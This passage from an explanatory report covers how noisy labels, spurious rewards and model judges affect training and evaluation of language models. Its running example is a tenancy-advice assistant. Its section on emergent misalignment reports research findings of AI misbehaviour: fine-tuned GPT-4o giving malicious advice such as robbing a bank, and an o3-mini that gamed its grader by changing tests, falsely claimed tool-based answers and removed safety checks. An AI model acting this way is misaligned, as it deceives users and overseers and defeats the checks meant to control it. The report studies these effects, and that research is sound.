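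In these tests, the teacher had learned from the same kind of question it later labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs damaged in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than its teacher. This is closer to the tenant's problem, since an annotator who learned tenancy law before May 2026 is also labelling something unfamiliar and may not notice.

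Jeon and colleagues improved the results by using several teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. The most accurate teacher usually got the most weight. Training started with examples on which all the teachers agreed. This method should help when the teachers make different mistakes, but if they all learned the old rent rules, the examples they agree on will include the error.

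### Random rewards and leaked test questions

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If random rewards are nearly as good as correct ones, checking the data would hardly seem worth the effort.

The improvement is strange because random rewards shouldn't push the model in any direction on average, just as training on an unselected sample of its own answers shouldn't. Something else must have caused the improvement, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

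*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours reasoning the model already tends to use, and that Qwen's usual reasoning works well in mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Part of the apparent gain also came from adapting to the prompt format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

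Leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using OLMo. It compares a version of the model from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised data had begun. Both versions trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

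In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. If the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

The training in that test contained no math problems and no information about which answers were right, so it must have made existing ability easier to use rather than taught the model any arithmetic. The impressive figures are also the best of many runs. With the earlier version's stored answers, the later version reached 80% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

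The dispute isn't settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting, and Gupta and Joshi note that the studies differ in their models, prompts and training settings. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so doubts about Qwen affect much of what researchers know about faulty rewards. Either way, random rewards can't help with the tenant's question, because practice can't make a model recall a law it never learned.

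### When the answer key is really wrong

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen on an answer key meant to contain only wrong answers, and it improved by about 24 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and others had a correct answer in an unexpected format. After a fuller check using GPT-5 Pro, an automatic comparison and some manual review, they removed 16.4% of the data.

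After retraining on the 12,769 remaining problems, the same model scored 8.5 to 10 points below a model trained on correct answers, depending on the test. It also did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box, so training on wrong answers probably helped mostly by teaching the format. When the answer key contained random numbers instead of plausible mistakes, accuracy fell below its level before training.

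The wrong answers came from Qwen, so training rewarded the model for mistakes it already tended to make. Qwen's average reward was 149% higher when it was trained on these answers than when it was trained on the correct ones. A developer who saw only the reward would have chosen the data with the wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training algorithms. When half the answers were wrong, none did much better than the standard method. Some of these algorithms correct for a known rate of random errors, but here the errors depended on the question.

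Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. The researchers found errors in 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models. This result is more relevant to production data than the artificial tests, because the people who wrote the queries were trying to get them right.

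### Training on a model's own answers, round after round

A developer who repeatedly trains a model on its unchecked logs is training it on its own answers. On average this changes nothing, but each round uses a limited sample, and chance differences between the samples accumulate.

In a simplified version, a model gives the hedged answer with probability $p$. The developer samples $n$ answers and trains a new model to reproduce their shares exactly. If $p'$ is the new probability, its average is still $p$, but the variety of answers shrinks:

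$$\mathbb{E}\left[p'(1-p')\right] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right) p(1-p)$$

With 100 answers per round, only about 37% of the variety remains on average after 100 rounds. Eventually the model gives only one answer, and the chance that it is the hedged one equals the hedged answer's original share. Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and if it is absent, it never comes back. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. It happens more slowly in practice because real models learn from related examples and developers use much larger samples, but an unusual type of lease may appear only a few times in a whole log, so it could still be lost.

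Checking the answers before training changes the outcome. Suppose a checker keeps right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A mediocre checker is enough to improve a model if it keeps a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones ($a > b$, or equivalently a positive $J$). If it keeps 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 98% after ten rounds, ignoring random variation. But on rent review clauses, annotators who keep 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would take a model from 80% down to 6% after ten rounds.

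Majority voting also acts as a checker, and it can fail the same way. It can help on a small set of questions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen those problems before. In another study, every method that relied only on the model's own judgement eventually collapsed on larger training sets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

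In a third study, three models trained on majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

An outside check largely prevents this in mathematics, but there is no equivalent check for a lease. In one study, three models were rewarded for giving the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean accepted a formal proof of it. They did about as well on average as when they were rewarded for matching correct answers (35.4% compared with 35.6% in one case).

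### Wrong advice and behaviour elsewhere

Wrong labels can also change how a model behaves on subjects the labels don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts, counting replies that showed an intent to harm people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every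 set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong advice, possibly because models trained on the obvious kind gave more absurd replies, which the researchers didn't count. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

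Wang and colleagues traced the change to patterns in the model's internal activations. The most important one, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that shifting towards a malicious one is an easy way to make wrong advice more likely, but that this character also behaves badly in other contexts.

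They then varied the share of wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, when the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o with five mixtures. The results for legal advice follow, with those for obviously wrong answers before the slash and those for subtly wrong answers after it.

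| Correct training answers | Legal answers rated acceptable or better | Harmful replies to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% / 15% | 29.7% / 46.5% |
| 25% | 59% / 90% | 2.3% / 0% |
| 50% | 92% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 99% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 90% | 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% |

These figures don't support the warning in the paper's conclusion that performance and safety drop dramatically when only 10% of the data is wrong. The share of legal questions graded "excellent" did fall, from 78% for the original GPT-4o to 9% for the models trained on 90% correct data. However, the experiment had no model trained on entirely correct data, so the style of the training answers, rather than the errors, could have caused the drop.

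The two studies differ on how much wrong data is dangerous. Their health results can't be compared directly because Ouyang and colleagues' table of harmful replies for health repeats the one for finance. Together, the studies suggest that the threshold depends on the subject and the test, and that a model can give noticeably worse legal advice without becoming malicious.

### Does ordinary unchecked data do this?

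The bad answers in these experiments were deliberate. Wang and colleagues also trained models on real human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong solutions to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned replies, but they were also becoming incoherent, and training on correct human answers had nearly the same effect. When the researchers left out the incoherent versions, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the toxic persona was barely active.

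A plausible reason for the difference is that thousands of answers that are all wrong in ways that could hurt the reader suggest an adviser who doesn't care about people. When an assistant tells a tenant to pay under an outdated rule, ignorance is a better explanation than indifference, especially if most of its other answers are right.

Mixing ordinary data in with the bad also seems to reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half harmful advice and half normal chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Whether bad data causes misalignment also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and stopping the training early mostly avoided it. But size doesn't reliably predict the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that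 OLMo 3 7B, a small model, gave misaligned replies more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice.

Flawed rewards are a more realistic danger than malicious data. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time, because its grader didn't detect when the model changed the tests. Nobody had written any bad examples for it. The model gave no misaligned replies to the 44 prompts, but it was more likely than a version trained with a stricter grader to claim it had answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. The same thing could happen when a model is trained on user approval, since users also reward the false claim that a booking succeeded.

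Emergent misalignment is probably not the main risk of training on an ordinary log, as long as most of the answers are sound. When it does occur, it can be easy to reverse. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. But to use this remedy, a developer has to notice the problem and have some examples that are known to be correct.

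### A test with the same mistakes

Developers normally discover such problems by setting aside part of the data and testing the model on it. If random errors affect both parts, this still works to some extent. Let $e$ be the model's true error rate and $r$ the error rate of the test labels. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is:

$$(1-e)(1-r) + er = 1 - r - e(1-2r)$$

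A perfect model scores only 70% at $r = 0.3$, so the level is misleading, but a better model still gets a higher score.

Systematic label errors can even cause a test to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions ask whether a rent review clause is enforceable. None of the clauses is, but 60 are labeled enforceable. All the other labels are right. One model knows the current law and answers every question correctly, so it scores 940. Another has learned from the same annotators and calls all 100 clauses enforceable. If it answers the other 900 questions correctly, it scores 960.

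| | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the current law | 100% | 94% |
| Model that learned the annotators' mistake | 90% | 96% |

The developer would release the second model. A test ten times as large would only make the choice look safer.

Checking the model's confidence against the same labels doesn't help either. If 60% of such clauses are labeled enforceable when none of them are, a model that gives each one a 60% chance of being enforceable will look perfectly calibrated.

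Even a correctly measured error rate can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of model judges that grade answers without a reference answer. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. A developer who measured this judge's accuracy once and kept using it on later models would badly underestimate how many wrong answers it missed.

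## What a small checked sample can recover

If a developer can't trust its labels, it can have a reliable expert check a random sample of the model's recent answers. A few hundred checks can show fairly accurately how often the model is wrong overall. They reveal much less about rare requests, and they are usually too few to train the model to do better.

### What 300 correct answers establish

Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant, and a lawyer checks 300 randomly chosen answers without finding an error. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^{300}$. At an error rate of 1% it is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is even lower. The charity can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of $n$ answers without an error, the limit is:

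$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit depends on the chosen confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection match a description, uses 90% instead of 95%, which lowers the limit to $2.3/n$.

Showing that an error rate is low takes many checks. The lawyer would need to check 3,000 answers and find no errors to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. If she finds errors in 15 of the 300 answers, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks.

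A limit of 1% would still allow up to 25 million cases a day on ChatGPT, which handles 2.5 billion messages a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur often enough to matter once the public uses a model.

The 300 correct answers don't rule out that the assistant is always wrong about some topic. If 0.5% of the charity's requests are about rent review clauses and the assistant gets every one wrong, a random sample of 300 will still contain no errors 22% of the time.

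### Sampling by type of request

The charity can fix this by sampling each type of request separately. Suppose 1% of its requests are about rent clauses. A random sample of 300 would contain about three, so the lawyer instead checks 100 answers about rent clauses and 200 about everything else. She finds 60 errors in the first group and 10 in the second.

The charity now knows that the assistant gets about 60% of rent clauses wrong, give or take 10 points. For the overall error rate, it has to weight each type by its share of real requests, $w_k$:

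$$\hat e = \sum_k w_k\, \hat e_k = 0.01 \times 60\% + 0.99 \times 5\% = 5.55\%$$

Without the weights, 70 errors in 300 answers would look like an error rate of 23%. Moving checks to rent clauses makes the overall estimate slightly less precise (a margin of about 3.0 points instead of 2.6), but finding the problem is worth that loss of precision.

OpenAI has dealt with much rarer requests. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 300 messages would have only a 3% chance of containing one. The company therefore had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, with reductions of 39% for psychosis and other severe symptoms (677 responses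 reviewed), 52% for suicide and self-harm (630), and 42% for emotional reliance on AI (507). The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time, so these labels are less certain than the lawyer's should be.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its related automated tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. A developer can use such a test to compare two models on hard cases, but not to estimate how many users get a bad answer.

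Someone also has to find the rare requests. Suppose 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers could discard the false ones, but they would never see the ten real cases the filter missed, and those may be the cases where the signs are subtle and the assistant does worst.

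### Correcting a model judge

The charity could also have a model judge grade its whole log. Suppose the judge passes 92% of 100,000 answers. The usual margin of error would be under 0.2 percentage points, but it covers only chance variation in the sample, not the judge's mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly.

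A better method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. It averages the judge's verdicts over all the data, then adds the average difference between the human's and the judge's verdicts on a small checked sample. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict and $Y$ the human's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With $N$ judged answers and $n$ checked ones, the estimate is:

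$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f_j\right)$$

Suppose the lawyer checks 400 randomly chosen answers, and the judge has wrongly passed 7% of them and wrongly failed 1%.

| Judge's verdict | Lawyer's verdict | Answers | Lawyer minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 340 | 0 |
| Pass | Fail | 28 | −1 |
| Fail | Pass | 4 | +1 |
| Fail | Fail | 28 | 0 |

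The average difference is (4 − 28)/400 = −6 points, so the estimated share of correct answers is 92 − 6 = 86%. Its 95% margin of error depends on how much the differences vary ($\sigma^2_{Y-f}$) and how much the judge's verdicts vary ($\sigma^2_f$):

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0764}{400} + \frac{0.0736}{100{,}000}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

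The 400 checked answers alone also give 86%, but with a margin of 3.4 points. Without the judge, the lawyer would need to check about 630 answers to reduce the margin to 2.7 points, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts have saved her about 230 checks. Another million verdicts would save her almost no further checks, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 checked answers.

The basic method can do worse than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. The best weight here is about 0.8. With plenty of judged data, $n$ checks are then worth about:

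$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human's. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so the 400 checks are worth about 650. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This judge falls just short of 0.4 even though it agrees with the lawyer 92% of the time, because a judge that passed everything would agree with her 86% of the time.

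Better judges reduce the number of human labels needed, but only up to a point. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge giving pass-or-fail verdicts is no more accurate at the task than the model it is judging, no correction method can reduce that number by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing its newest model usually has no stronger model to use as the judge, so it should expect to save less than half of the human labels.

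### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the checked answers are a random sample of the same data the judge graded. Otherwise, the sample's average difference won't apply to the rest. If tenants with serious disputes tend to opt out of review, neither the judge nor the lawyer sees their chats. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when labels are missing for reasons related to the outcome, every method tested gives biased estimates, including using the human labels alone.

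The judge also has to be independent of the checked sample. If the charity keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until it matches the lawyer on those 400 answers, the judge will look better on them than on the other 99,600. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes the margin of error too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses one small labelled set both to train a predictor and to measure its mistakes. The method splits the set into parts, trains a predictor on all but one, measures its mistakes on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. This gives more precise results than setting some labels aside only for training.

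The formula also assumes the lawyer's verdicts are correct. If she mistakenly applies the rent rules from before May 2026, the correction moves the estimate towards her mistake. The sample can't be tiny either, because the margin of error relies on an approximation that works poorly with few labels. Arawjo's software doesn't report results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

A judge's error rate can change from one model to the next, so an old correction can make a worse model look better. Suppose the charity tries a new model and the judge passes 94% of its answers. With the old correction of −6 points, the new model appears to score 88%, up from the old model's 86%. But if the new model's mistakes are more convincing, the judge might wrongly pass 12% of its answers and still wrongly fail 1%. The new model's true score would then be 83%, which is lower than the old model's.

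*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, using a related correction based on the judge's $J$, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. On biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. With a shared correction, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model higher. Each new model therefore needs its own checked sample. At ten minutes per answer, checking 400 answers takes about 67 hours.

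A judge's accuracy can also differ between types of request. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge that can easily tell whether an answer about the capital of France is right but struggles with the best way to cook a hamburger. The paper's method corrects each type separately and weights each result by that type's share of the data. This makes the overall estimate more precise when the judge's accuracy varies a lot between types. The separate corrections also reveal problems that an average hides, since an overall correction of −6 points could be −5 for most requests and −60 for rent clauses.

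### Which answers should people see?

A random sample includes many easy answers that the judge has already graded correctly. A developer can instead have people check the answers where the judge is least certain, which works well for fixing individual labels. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident.

If the developer also wants to measure the error rate, it has to correct for choosing harder answers. Fisch and colleagues describe an earlier method that weights each checked answer by one over its chance of selection. An answer with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 answers, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Every answer therefore needs some chance of selection, including those the judge labels with high confidence.

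Checking mostly low-confidence answers can make the estimated error rate less precise if the judge is often wrong when its confidence is high. Suppose the judge has high confidence in half of the answers and low confidence in the rest, and the lawyer checks 40 from the high-confidence half and 360 from the other, instead of 200 from each. If the assistant's error rates are 2% in the high-confidence half and 40% in the low-confidence half, the margin of error for the overall rate shrinks slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3 percentage points. But if 30% of the high-confidence answers are wrong, the margin grows from 4.6 to 7.5 points.

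Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, observed this in existing sets of human judgements, revealing only the labels for the answers each method selected. They recommend starting with a simple method, which sorts the answers into about ten groups by the judge's score, checks the same share of each group, and averages the human labels with each group weighted by its size. Adding the best fixed correction based on the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. One method that targeted uncertain answers beat the same procedure with random selection for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat the simple method for only four.

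Another approach is to run two judges and have people check the answers on which the judges disagree. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of answers and both be wrong on only 1%. Checking that 18% would remove nine-tenths of either judge's mistakes. But if half of each judge's mistakes are shared, both judges will give the same wrong verdict on 5% of answers, and nobody will check those. Two judges that learned the old rent rules would share this kind of systematic error.

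### Learning when to ask a person

A developer can also learn from data which examples to send to people. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes such a system from the research institute Ai2. It decides whether a person or a model should compare two answers when the goal is to train a reward model:

1. Collect comparisons from both people and GPT-4 for the same pairs of answers. Ai2 built a dataset of more than 10,000 such pairs, called MultiPref, using crowdworkers.
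2. Make different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, train a reward model on each, and record its score on RewardBench.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, such as how many had long requests or two similar answers.
4. Use the formula to predict the scores of many new mixtures without training on them, and choose the best one.

The chosen mixture, in which people labelled only about 37% of the pairs, produced a better reward model than human labels for all of them. The pattern was similar on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on requests that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple requests may not need a person, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for models.

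The result also implies that many of the human labels were less useful than GPT-4's, because otherwise replacing them wouldn't have helped. This is plausible for crowdworkers but might not be true of a lawyer judging tenancy questions. The system learns what raises a RewardBench score, so it would send rent clauses to people only if doing so helped on that test. The 37% is probably out of date, since current models are much better judges than GPT-4 was.

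### Measuring a model and training it

Measuring a judge's mistakes doesn't correct its individual verdicts. In the charity's log, about 14,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrong, and the lawyer has identified only 56 of them. If the charity discards every answer the judge fails before training on the log, it removes about 7,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones. About 7,000 of the remaining 92,000 are still wrong, so the data is 92% correct instead of 86%. But the remaining mistakes are the ones the judge can't detect, so many of them probably follow a pattern that a model can learn.

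The 400 checked answers would be reliable training data, but there are too few of them for most purposes. Having only one or two examples of each kind of request matters little when estimating an overall error rate, but training has to improve the answers to each kind. If the 400 answers cover 200 kinds of request equally, the model gets two examples of each. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests.

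In principle, a developer could apply the same correction to training. It would compute the loss with the judge's labels, then add the average difference, on the checked sample, between the loss with human labels and the loss with the judge's labels. Fisch and colleagues use such a corrected loss to estimate averages. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their guarantees for much simpler problems than training a language model, such as estimating an average or fitting a logistic regression. A large model could memorise the 400 answers, and its losses on them would then not represent its losses on the rest.

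Developers can also use the small sample to calibrate rules that label more data. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used up to 10% of the labels in large comparison datasets to develop simple rules, such as preferring the longer answer, and combined the rules to label the rest. The added labels improved reward models that had few original labels, but the benefit shrank as the number of original labels grew. On one large dataset of human choices, the length rule matched people's choices only 52% of the time, and no rule exceeded 60%.

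A small sample can be enough when the lesson is narrow. For example, training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Similarly, a single checked answer about rent clauses is enough for the assistant to answer the next tenant correctly, if it can find that answer when it needs it.

### A verdict or the right answer

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with agents that learn without changing their weights. After each task, the agent writes a short rule about what to do in such a situation and saves it in a searchable memory.

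The agents helped simulated bank customers with 97 tasks, each attempted four times. They could search about 700 policy documents, and a program checked whether each task had left the bank's database in the correct state. One version of the agent had no memory. Another learned only whether it had succeeded, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The first four rows of the table are for Mistral Large, an open-weight model.

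| | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of the 84 that the agent without memory never solved | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Chance of solving a task again on the next attempt | – | 88% | 65% |
| Success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

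The verdict alone raised Mistral's success rate by 3.9 points, while the right answer raised it by 10.6. This makes sense because a verdict of failure rules out only one of many sequences of actions, whereas the right answer shows one that works. Agents given only a verdict were better at repeating their successes, perhaps because they had mostly found those solutions themselves.

The difference should be smaller for questions with few possible answers. If an agent tells the tenant that her clause is enforceable and then learns that this was wrong, it can infer that the clause is unenforceable. But it still wouldn't learn how much notice the landlord has to give, or that lodgers aren't covered.

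The rules also helped other models. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with the memory Claude had built, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the memory Mistral had built. A lawyer's correction could therefore remain useful when the charity changes models.

These results come from a company testing its own memory system, with one run per condition. The agents also repeated the same 97 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would do better on new kinds of task. The biggest limitation is that the feedback was always correct. The system instructs agents never to contradict or weaken a stored rule marked as verified, which is sensible if the rule is right. But a rule about rent clauses that was correct in April 2026 could have stayed in memory after the law changed. The system has automatic processes for removing old entries and resolving conflicts, but the experiment didn't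 test them on a rule that had changed.
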